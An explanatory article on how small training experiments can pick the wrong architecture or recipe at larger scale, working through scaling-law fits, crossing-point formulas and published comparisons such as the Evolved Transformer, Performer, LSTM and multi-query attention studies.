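# When small training experiments pick the wrong winner: rank reversals between architectures and training recipes at larger scale

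## What a small-run comparison is and how its ranking can change

Developers of large language models choose between designs by training a small model with each and using the better design for the large run. Sometimes the design that wins at small scale performs worse at large scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared the standard Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, with the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search. Below 20 million parameters, the Evolved Transformer had the lower prediction error (2.45 against 2.47), but at two to three billion parameters its error was higher (1.55 against 1.49).

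Developers rarely settle such questions at full size because they can seldom afford to do the full-size run twice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this as the reason to get the settings right beforehand, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, start from the same constraint. The first stage of training described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs. Testing a second version of one component at that size would have taken about four more weeks on the same machines.

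Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6% paid for the final training of released models. Their figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending covers experiments of all sizes, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the share for small comparisons alone is unknown.

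A training *recipe* is everything that determines a run: architecture, data, optimizer, schedule and settings. An *ablation* compares runs that differ in one component of the recipe. A *proxy run* is a small run used to make a decision about a larger one, the *target run*. A *rank reversal* happens when option A beats option B in proxy runs but loses to it at the target scale. Reflection AI required every change to the recipe for Beam to pass through a "ladder" of models from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters before the 23-billion target. (These sizes include only the parameters used for any one token, which for Beam is about 23 billion out of 501 billion.) The company found little signal in models below half a billion.

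### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

The parameters of a network, N in number, are the values that training adjusts. Tokens are the word fragments into which software cuts the training text, and D is the number of them that the model trains on. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run (floating-point operations, or FLOPs). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the usual estimate. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, in which training works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, another 4N. Over D tokens this gives

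C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, and Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, warn that it may fail for models with very long inputs. The estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model 12 layers deep and 768 numbers wide has about 85 million parameters without the table and 124 million with it. The table is a tiny share of a model with a hundred billion parameters, so the choice of whether to count it affects the estimate far more for small runs than for large ones.

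For Beam, the formula gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, compute grows with the square of model size. A result from a 6-billion-parameter run then has to hold over about a 15-fold increase in compute to apply to the target run, and a result from a 300-million-parameter run over about a 6,000-fold increase.

Most of these comparisons score models by *validation loss*, the average prediction error on text that the developer held out of training, so lower is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token in advance, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻², about 13.5%.

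*Hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training starts, such as the batch size or the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate usually varies over a run, rising to a peak during *warmup* and falling during *decay*. Beam's learning rate rose over the first 0.75% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to a thousandth of its peak. A *random seed* is a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds end with slightly different scores.

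A *scaling law* ties these quantities together. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty falls as the model or the data grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit to data reconstructed from a figure is

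L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should therefore reach a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss should be about 1.97, and E accounts for all but 0.16 of it. These constants describe one recipe on one dataset. A different recipe can have different constants, and a proxy run measures only one point on each curve.

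### Four explanations for a changed ranking

König and colleagues treat an ablation as an attempt to measure a treatment effect, which is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for a given recipe. A proxy run estimates that effect for a small recipe, but the developer wants to know it for the large one. König and colleagues call the proxy valid only if the two effects are equal, though picking the winner only requires that they have the same sign.

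In a *true reversal*, both options are well trained at both sizes and the sign of the effect really changes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a recent example in which repeating the same Wikipedia-derived text 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times at 35 million parameters, but 24 repetitions won by 0.139 nat at 80 million. Both losses fall as the models grow, and the order changes when the trailing option's extra improvement exceeds the original gap. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the standard Transformer's loss fell by 0.98 and the Evolved Transformer's by 0.90. That difference of 0.08 moved the standard design from 0.02 behind to 0.06 ahead. Repeating the smallest runs a hundred times would measure the 0.02 gap very precisely but give no information about the 0.08 difference in improvement.

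A *shrinking gain* is an advantage that gets smaller as scale increases but doesn't reverse. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. They found that the fastest kind was 1.4 times as fast as the usual choice, AdamW, at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. This doesn't affect a developer who only needs to know which optimizer to use, but one who budgeted a target run around a 1.4-fold speedup will have budgeted too little compute. Runs of this size don't show whether the ratio would fall below 1 at a hundred billion parameters.

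An *artefact* arises when the small comparison measures something other than the merits of the two options, most often how thoroughly each was tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) drew hyperparameter settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. 7.9% of settings did so for a model of 4 million parameters, and 28.1% for one of 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including a good setting at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. If the inventor of option A tries sixteen settings at 4 million parameters but only four for the baseline, option A has a 73% chance of getting a good setting and the baseline 28%. Option A will often win without being any better, and its lead will tend to fade in larger models, where good settings are easier to find. This looks the same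 as a real gain that shrinks with scale, or even a reversal. Researchers can tell the difference by retuning the small runs and checking whether the original order survives.

The best settings depend on the option, so a comparison that gives both options identical settings can still mislead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that minor changes to the hyperparameters can change which training data appears better. Accounting errors also produce misleading results. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed over how to divide compute between model size and data. Li and colleagues describe follow-up work that traced this disagreement to choices such as warmup, tuning and which parameters to count.

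*Noise* can also change a ranking. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter baseline with three seeds and got average benchmark accuracies of 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. One modification scored 48.63%, which is 0.48 points above the lowest baseline run but only 0.10 above the highest. The spread between seeds is the *noise floor*, and seven of the 19 modifications scored within two standard deviations of the baseline average. When Zhao and colleagues repeated seven promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, all seven still beat the baseline, but their order bore little relation to their order at the smaller scale (a rank correlation of −0.27). With gaps this narrow, it would be a mistake to count those changes in order as reversals.

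The Evolved Transformer's lead over the standard design at the smallest size is also doubtful, because it was only 0.02 and the model had 19 million parameters against the standard design's 16 million. The result at the largest size is more reliable, since the Evolved Transformer did worse there despite using more compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss, such as 0.03 nat, is hard to interpret by itself. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert improvements into compute. If a model trained with a change using compute C gets the same score that the unchanged recipe would reach with compute C′, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the change improves the score as much as five times the compute would. This measure assumes that the developer trains the unchanged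 recipe as well as possible. If the baseline is poorly trained, it needs a larger C′ to match the score, which overstates the gain.

The formula from Besiroglu and colleagues can convert a lead in loss into a gain in compute. It gives the unchanged recipe a loss of 2.53 with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. If a modified recipe reaches 2.50 with the same compute, the part of the loss above E falls from 0.713 to 0.683. Under the formula's constants, that part falls roughly as compute to the power 0.178, so the unchanged recipe would need (0.713/0.683)^(1/0.178), or about 1.27 times the compute, to make up the 0.03 nat. At 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, where only 0.16 nat above E is left, the same 1.27-fold gain in compute lowers the loss by less than 0.007 nat. A lead in loss can thus shrink to about a quarter of its size while the equivalent gain in compute stays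 the same, so anyone who reports a shrinking gain needs to state whether it is measured in loss or compute.

The gain can vary with scale, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat it as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. Measuring the gain only at one small size would have greatly understated the Transformer's advantage at larger scale.

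Reflection AI uses this idea to decide which changes to accept. The company fits a curve to the baseline's losses across the ladder and uses it to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match each modified run. It accepts a change if the gain holds reliably across sizes and the change doesn't harm stability or benchmark results. It ignores compute differences below 5%, which it attributes to seeds and sampling. In the one-billion-parameter example, a 5% difference in compute corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.006 nat.

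### Why this matters for safety

Developers also use small runs to get a first estimate of how safety changes to training affect capability. A change meant to make a model less likely to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative, presumably stands a better chance of adoption if its *alignment tax*, the capability the model loses because of it, looks small. Small runs will underestimate a tax that grows with scale, and a tax of 3% in compute would go unnoticed under a 5% noise threshold. Small runs can also overestimate the tax and lead developers to reject a good measure. König and colleagues give a related example from privacy research, where experimenters often estimate how much private text a model leaks by training a finished model on that text several times, although in ordinary pretraining the model would see it once. This overstates the leak, and a developer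 who trusts the result may give up performance for protection that the model did not need. Reflection AI found that, under the same setup, moving from a 100-billion-parameter model to a 501-billion-parameter one cut wrongful refusals of harmless requests, a side effect of safety training, by 48.7%, so the smaller model alone would have made this side effect look almost twice as large.

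## Architectures whose losses fall at different rates as compute grows

A developer who trains two well-tuned recipes at several sizes can plot each recipe's loss against compute. Part of the loss is E, the error that no amount of compute removes. The rest is the *excess loss*, which usually falls roughly as a power of compute:

L − E = a·C^(−b)

The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast it falls. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b. Two lines with different slopes always cross, and the ranking reverses if they cross between the proxy run and the target run.

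### Where two curves cross

Suppose that recipes 1 and 2 have the same E, which is reasonable if they train on the same data cut into the same tokens. At the crossing, their excess losses are equal:

a₁·C^(−b₁) = a₂·C^(−b₂)

Rearranging gives C^(b₁ − b₂) = a₁/a₂, so the crossing point is

C* = (a₁/a₂)^(1/(b₁ − b₂))

The coefficients are awkward to work with, because a is the excess loss that the line would show at a single FLOP, far outside any experiment. Developers do know the lead at the compute they tested, C₀. If recipe 1's excess loss there is r times recipe 2's, then multiplying compute by k divides that ratio by k^(b₁ − b₂). The ratio reaches 1 at

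C*/C₀ = r^(1/(b₁ − b₂))

If recipe 2 has 3% less excess loss at C₀, so that r = 1/0.97, and the exponents are 0.050 for recipe 1 and 0.045 for recipe 2, the curves cross at (1/0.97)^200, or about 440, times C₀. Recipe 1 would need 1.84 times as much compute to match recipe 2's loss at C₀, so most developers would count the 3% lead as a large improvement.

The crossing point is very sensitive to both the lead and the gap between the exponents. The table gives it as a multiple of C₀ for different values of each.

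| Lead of recipe 2 at C₀ | Exponent gap 0.008 | Exponent gap 0.005 | Exponent gap 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| 3% | 45 | 440 | 4 million |
| 5% | 610 | 29,000 | 140 billion |

If recipe 2 leads by 3%, a gap of 0.008 between the exponents reverses the ranking at a scale many research groups can reach. A gap of 0.002 delays the reversal to about 4 million times C₀, so recipe 2 is better for most purposes. If recipe 2 also has the larger exponent, its lead grows with compute and the curves never cross.

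In a ladder like Reflection AI's, the largest proxy uses roughly 400 times the compute of the smallest, and the target uses about 6,000 times the compute of the smallest. If recipe 2 has a 3% lead on the bottom rung and the exponents differ by 0.005 in recipe 1's favor, the recipes look almost exactly tied on the top rung. At the target, recipe 2 has 1.3% more excess loss and would need about a third more compute to catch up. A developer who looked at the whole ladder, rather than only the top rung, would see that recipe 2's lead had been shrinking steadily and would have good reason to choose recipe 1.

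Detecting that trend takes precise measurements. Over a tenfold increase in compute, an exponent gap of 0.005 shifts the ratio of excess losses by only 1.2%. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that is about 0.008 nat, barely more than the 0.006 nat equivalent of Reflection AI's 5% noise threshold. The predicted crossing is also sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If each could be off by up to 0.001, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.007, and the crossing anywhere from about 78 to 26,000 times C₀. The formula is therefore useful for checking whether a reversal before the target is plausible, but it can't reliably predict where the reversal will happen.

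### Ten architectures at up to five sizes

Before 2022, researchers often tested a new architecture at only one or two sizes and assumed that its advantage would carry over to others. Tay and colleagues measured how performance changed with scale for many architectures. They trained more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, covering what they count as ten architectures. They trained every model for 2¹⁹ steps (about 524,000) on the English part of C4, a large collection of web text, using the same optimizer, the same form of learning-rate schedule and the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They then trained each model for another 100,000 steps on a mixture of the language tests GLUE, the harder SuperGLUE, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension.

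The next table gives their pre-training losses. Several of the designs replace *attention*, the mechanism through which each token in a Transformer draws on information from other tokens, or reduce the computation it needs. The standard Transformer has 16 million parameters at the tiny size and 60 million, 223 million, 738 million and 2.9 billion at the next four sizes. The other designs' parameter counts differ, in some cases greatly.

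| Architecture | Main difference from the standard Transformer | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | none | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | layout found by automated search | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| MoS-Transformer | blends several predictions at the output | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| GLU-Transformer | gates in the layers between attention steps | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
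| Funnel Transformer | shortens the input from layer to layer | 2.58 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| Universal Transformer | applies the same layer repeatedly | 2.73 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 1.67 | – |
| Switch Transformer | uses only part of the network for each token | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Performer | cheaper approximation of attention | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |
| ALBERT | shares parameters across all layers | – | 2.36 | 2.28 | 2.20 | – |
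| LConv | lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| DConv | dynamic convolutions | 2.46 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 1.82 | – |
| MLP-Mixer | simple learned mixing of input tokens | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |

The architectures improve at different rates. Tay and colleagues report that from base to large, the Performer's loss fell by 2.7% and the standard Transformer's by 8.4% (the rounded losses in the table give about 3% and 8%). The compute needed for Performer's attention grows in proportion to the length of the text, while ordinary attention's grows with the square of the length, which makes Performer attractive for long documents. But the gap between its loss and the standard Transformer's grew from 0.41 at the tiny size to 0.55 at the large one. LConv was only 0.03 behind the standard Transformer at the tiny size, so a developer who saw only those models might have judged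 the two nearly equal, but at the large size LConv was 0.26 behind.

When Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's loss against compute, the standard Transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. The Universal Transformer had 0.50, the Evolved Transformer 0.44, Performer 0.25 and ALBERT 0.08. These slopes can't go into the crossing formula, because the fits don't subtract E. An architecture with a lower slope also doesn't always lose its lead. The MoS-Transformer had a slope of 0.43 but a lower loss than the standard Transformer at every size, though its largest version used 1.8 times the compute of the standard Transformer's.

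At the tiny size, the Evolved Transformer led narrowly but used 8% more compute per forward pass. Between the tiny and small sizes, its loss fell by 0.41 while its compute grew 3.2-fold. At that rate, cutting its compute by 8% would raise its loss by about 0.03, which is more than its lead. The Evolved Transformer was therefore probably never ahead at equal compute. It also fell behind as early as the small size, despite having 79 million parameters against 60 million. Proxy runs of only 60 million parameters would have been enough for a developer to choose correctly.

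DConv shows the same pattern with a larger change. It led the standard Transformer by 0.01 at the tiny size while using 15% more compute, then trailed by 0.21 at the large size while using more than twice the compute. The deficit at the large size is hard to dismiss, but the lead at the tiny size could easily disappear with a second random seed. The data are therefore much better evidence that the losses fall at different rates than that a clear winner at small scale goes on to lose.

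### Falling loss and worse answers

The study's example of a model that gets worse as it grows is ALBERT. From the small to the large size, its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1 and its SQuAD score from 77.1 to 27.3, even though its pre-training loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20. All of ALBERT's layers share one set of parameters, so it had only 34 million parameters at the large size, although it used nearly as much compute as the standard Transformer there. Tay and colleagues note that their version also shared parameters between the part of the network that reads the input and the part that writes the output, which may explain some of the poor results.

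Other designs matched a Transformer's loss but scored much lower on SuperGLUE. The largest MLP-Mixer had the same loss as the large standard Transformer, 1.61, but scored 58.9 compared with the Transformer's 78.3. The largest LConv matched the base Transformer's loss of 1.75 but scored 64.1 compared with 74.0. Many SuperGLUE tasks require a model to compare two passages within its input. Tay and colleagues point out that convolutions are badly suited to this because they lack the flexible matching between tokens that attention provides. A crossing point calculated from loss can therefore be the wrong one for a developer who cares about the finished model's abilities.

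### How far to trust the slopes

The study trained every architecture with settings close to those of T5, an earlier standard Transformer. Using the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because each design may need its own learning rate and the best rate may change with size. If Performer needed a lower learning rate as it grew, the shared settings would flatten its curve and make a tuning problem look like a poor exponent. The study doesn't distinguish between the two. Each slope is also estimated from only three to five sizes, with a single result at each.

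Some designs changed shape as they grew. For the large Universal Transformer, Tay and colleagues widened one internal layer from 3,072 to 32,768, because repeating the shared layer more often had not helped. Its loss went from 0.16 above the standard Transformer's to 0.06 above, with less compute. That could reflect good scaling, or just a better shape that would also have helped the smaller versions. The largest Switch Transformer, by contrast, had a higher loss than the version one size down (1.62 against 1.56), and Tay and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that its scaling was "pretty sub-optimal". Switch is a mixture-of-experts design, and this one result would make the whole family seem to scale badly.

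The GLU-Transformer's SuperGLUE results show how noisy these scores can be. It scored 0.5 points above the standard Transformer at the base size, 4.0 points below at the large size and 1.4 points above at XL. Two smooth curves wouldn't cross twice like that without some unusual cause, and there is no sign of one in the pre-training loss, where GLU led by 0.05 at the large size and tied at XL. Most likely, something went wrong in fine-tuning the large model, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Tay and colleagues had included GLU because it did well in an earlier comparison by Narang and colleagues (2021). Gated layers like these later became a common choice in language models, but someone who judged them only by the large-size score would have rejected them.

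Tay and colleagues advise caution about using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive run. The results for Performer, the convolutional models and MLP-Mixer all support that advice, even if the exact slopes are uncertain, because the deficits at the larger sizes are much bigger than noise would explain. Tuning remains a possible cause of those deficits.

### Small changes and the switch from LSTMs

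Gundlach and colleagues handled the tuning problem more carefully, but with much smaller models. They compared Transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can process a passage's tokens in parallel. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs with 5% of the usual data. They then fitted a curve to how the best learning rate changed with size and used it to set the learning rates for the full runs.

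The first experiments tested individual components in a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. A gated activation called SwiGLU, a relative of the GLU design above, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17. Rotary position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text by rotating the numbers that represent it, gave a gain of 1.44 over the original method. Choosing among common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. Normalization and the optimizer gave the largest gains, each below 2.

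The gains from different components also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reverting four components to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the four separate gains gives a predicted 3.55-fold efficiency advantage for the modern version, but the measured advantage was 1.33-fold. For the whole step from LSTM to modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. A developer who tests ten changes one at a time against an old baseline and multiplies the gains will therefore overestimate the combined recipe, even if none of the gains changes with scale.

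To see how the gains behaved with scale, they set E at 1.9 and fitted the excess loss of each architecture:

| Architecture | Coefficient a | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM's lower exponent makes the Transformer's advantage grow. Let f be the gain, so that a Transformer with compute C/f matches an LSTM with compute C. Setting the two excess losses equal and solving for f gives

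f(C) = (a_LSTM/a_T)^(1/b_T) · C^(1 − b_LSTM/b_T)

where T stands for the modern Transformer. The power of C is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains that Gundlach and colleagues report correspond to excess losses of 3.4 and 2.5. Extending the lines to the compute of leading models in 2017, they get about 77.

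The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 29-fold figure may itself involve a short extrapolation, because the fit implies that an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach an excess loss of 2.5, while the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ by the 6ND estimate. An earlier version of the analysis, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes, gave gains of 28 and 91, which were later revised to 29 and 77.

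The coefficients and exponents can also go straight into the crossing formula:

C* = (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.026) ≈ 10¹³ FLOPs

The LSTM would have the lower loss only below this point, which is about a thousandth of the compute at which the fits begin. At the 40 tokens per parameter that Gundlach and colleagues used, 10¹³ FLOPs corresponds to a model of about 200,000 parameters. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an embedding table with only four numbers per token would use up all of these parameters, so no sensible language model in this setup would be small enough to favor the LSTM. The Transformer has the lower loss in every usable proxy run, and small runs would mislead only about the size of its advantage at larger scale.

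The case for a true crossing is better in speech recognition. Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained acoustic models, which predict sound rather than text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence that LSTMs are more efficient than Transformers at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as evidence that Transformers improve faster with scale, which is the other condition for a reversal.

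### When "scale-invariant" is close enough

Gundlach and colleagues describe the differences between the modern and retro Transformers as largely scale-invariant, meaning that the gain stays the same as compute grows. The exponents in their table are close, at 0.093 and 0.089, so the description is fair for their purpose. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Combined, all the scale-invariant changes they tested contribute less than a factor of 10 to that increase.

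A gap of 0.004 still matters to someone choosing a recipe. By the formula for f, it would double the modern version's gain between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOPs. If the recipe that improves more slowly led by 3% in a proxy run, the same gap would reverse the ranking after about a 2,000-fold increase in compute. The confidence interval on each Transformer exponent is narrower than 0.001, so random error in the fits probably doesn't explain the difference. Imperfect tuning could, though. Gundlach and colleagues name tuning, the choice of E and the dataset as larger sources of uncertainty than the fitting.

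Gundlach and colleagues found how much tuning can matter when they stopped using *dropout*, an older LSTM practice that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorize a small dataset. Their best LSTM of one size had a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that earlier LSTM researchers recommended and 5.9 without dropout, a larger difference than any between architectures in the Evolved Transformer comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap in exponents, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They did check LSTMs with two layers, which performed worse than single-layer ones at every size.

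Extending the fitted lines to modern compute budgets greatly magnifies errors in their exponents. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the 2023 level in their analysis, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. Of this, a factor of 352 comes from switching to Transformers and another factor of 3.7 from the later revision of how to divide compute between parameters and data. They then widened and narrowed the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%. When they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they changed only the exponent and kept the coefficient fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is more sensible because the second also changes the losses that the experiments measured.

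In all these variants, scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress. This is reasonably strong evidence about language modelling between 2012 and 2023, though it relies heavily on one comparison. It is weaker evidence about the next ablation a developer will run, which is much more likely to test a new activation function than a replacement for the Transformer. Forethought, a research organization, argues that the scale-dependent share may be even larger, because later work found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute.

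### Do the best ideas look bad in small runs?

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. A developer relying on proxy runs would discard these algorithms and never learn of the mistake. Sanderson and colleagues examined whether such cases are common among major advances. They call an advance *compute-dependent* if it brings little benefit, or does harm, at low compute but brings large benefits at high compute. A *compute-independent* advance brings similar gains at both.

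From published results, they classified the Transformer, sparse attention, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention as compute-dependent, and layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent. They estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer from the original translation experiments, in which the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the best earlier system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. This comparison shows a large improvement at that scale, but not whether the gain was smaller at lower compute.

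A direct test used small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model would take about 600,000. In *sparse attention*, each token can attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Ordinary attention has several "heads" that each store their own record of the text, while in *multi-query attention* the heads share one record. The gains below are compute-equivalent, so a figure under 1 means the change made training less efficient.

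| Change | Loss, 50M | Loss, 110M | Gain, 50M | Gain, 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 3.542 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 3.535 | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 3.418 | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 3.532 | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Layer normalization | 3.725 | 3.498 | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| Rotary encoding | 3.725 | 3.398 | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| Last three combined | 3.656 | 3.287 | 3.483 | 1.800 |

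Sanderson and colleagues read the first two changes as evidence for their classification, because both hurt the smaller model and were nearly neutral in the larger one. Neither gain rose above 1, so the experiment shows that the harm shrank but doesn't show a benefit at any scale.

A more serious problem is that the reported gains contradict the reported losses. The gain is described as the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss. At 110 million parameters, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same 50,000 steps, so their gains should be at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.931 and 0.964. Either the losses or the gains must be wrong, or the calculation differed from the description. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from 0.087 behind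 the baseline to 0.124 ahead when the model roughly doubled in size. This would be a striking reversal, but the discrepancy makes the result too unreliable to count as one.

FlashAttention gives a rough estimate of the noise. It performs the same attention calculation in an order that moves less data around the chip, so it should leave the loss unchanged apart from tiny rounding effects. But its loss differed from the baseline's by 0.005 in the smaller model and 0.010 in the larger. Multi-query attention's lead of 0.007 in the larger model is smaller than that 0.010 difference, so it could be noise.

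The benefit of the "compute-independent" changes was no steadier across model sizes. Their combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 as the model grew, but their lead in loss grew from 0.143 to 0.255. The two sizes differ by about a factor of two, and both models were trained for a small part of their full training run, so the results can't establish which trend would continue. Sanderson and colleagues show that layer normalization and rotary encoding help in small models, which agrees with the component tests by Gundlach and colleagues.

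### The dispute over multi-query attention

Josephson (2025), one of the researchers on that project, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, written for a general audience. He argued that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. If so, an AI system that tried to improve AI algorithms without extra hardware would soon run short of compute for its experiments. He based this conclusion on an earlier version of the tests, which used one model of about 165 million parameters. He acknowledged that his classifications relied partly on the literature rather than on tests at several scales.

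A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Josephson's essay rejected its conclusion in a detailed reply, arguing that small experiments only need to identify changes that also work at large scale, even if the gains differ in size. According to the commenter, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOPs or less, which is about an hour's work for one modern AI chip and about seven orders of magnitude below a leading training run. Sanderson and colleagues give a consistent figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for the original Transformer.

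Multi-query attention is the reply's best example. Its inventor, Noam Shazeer, designed it to make finished models cheaper to run, but the tests measured training loss. When a model generates text, it stores a record of the earlier tokens for each attention head and reads these records again for every new token. If 32 heads share one record, the model stores a thirty-second as much data. Anyone can calculate this saving for a model of any size without training it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, says that multi-query attention does somewhat worse than ordinary attention on texts of a fixed length, but that its lower memory use made much longer texts practical.

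Shazeer's 2019 results, which Sanderson and colleagues themselves quote, also support the reply. On a small translation model, multi-query attention made generating a token 12 times faster, cutting the time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training time stayed about the same. The benefit was visible in small experiments from the start, and it became more valuable when developers began to serve large models with long inputs to many users. Treating multi-query attention as an advance that looks bad in small runs confuses a change in developers' needs with a change in the architecture's performance.

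The revised paper by Sanderson and colleagues adds sparse attention and a second model size, answering one of the reply's complaints, that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent change they had tested. It also acknowledges that researchers may first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, and defines the dependence by the scale at which the largest benefits appear. This claim is much weaker than the one in Josephson's essay, and the reply doesn't really dispute it.

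The reply's Transformer example shows that a good idea can pass a small test, but not how many good ideas failed one. The three famous advances are also a biased sample, as the reply concedes, because large improvements are easier to notice and may hold over a wider range of scales than typical ones. According to the reply, it is quite plausible that the unpublished methods of today's leading companies are harder to predict from small runs. Another commenter asked about false positives, the changes that win small comparisons and then disappoint, which a history of successful inventions leaves out.

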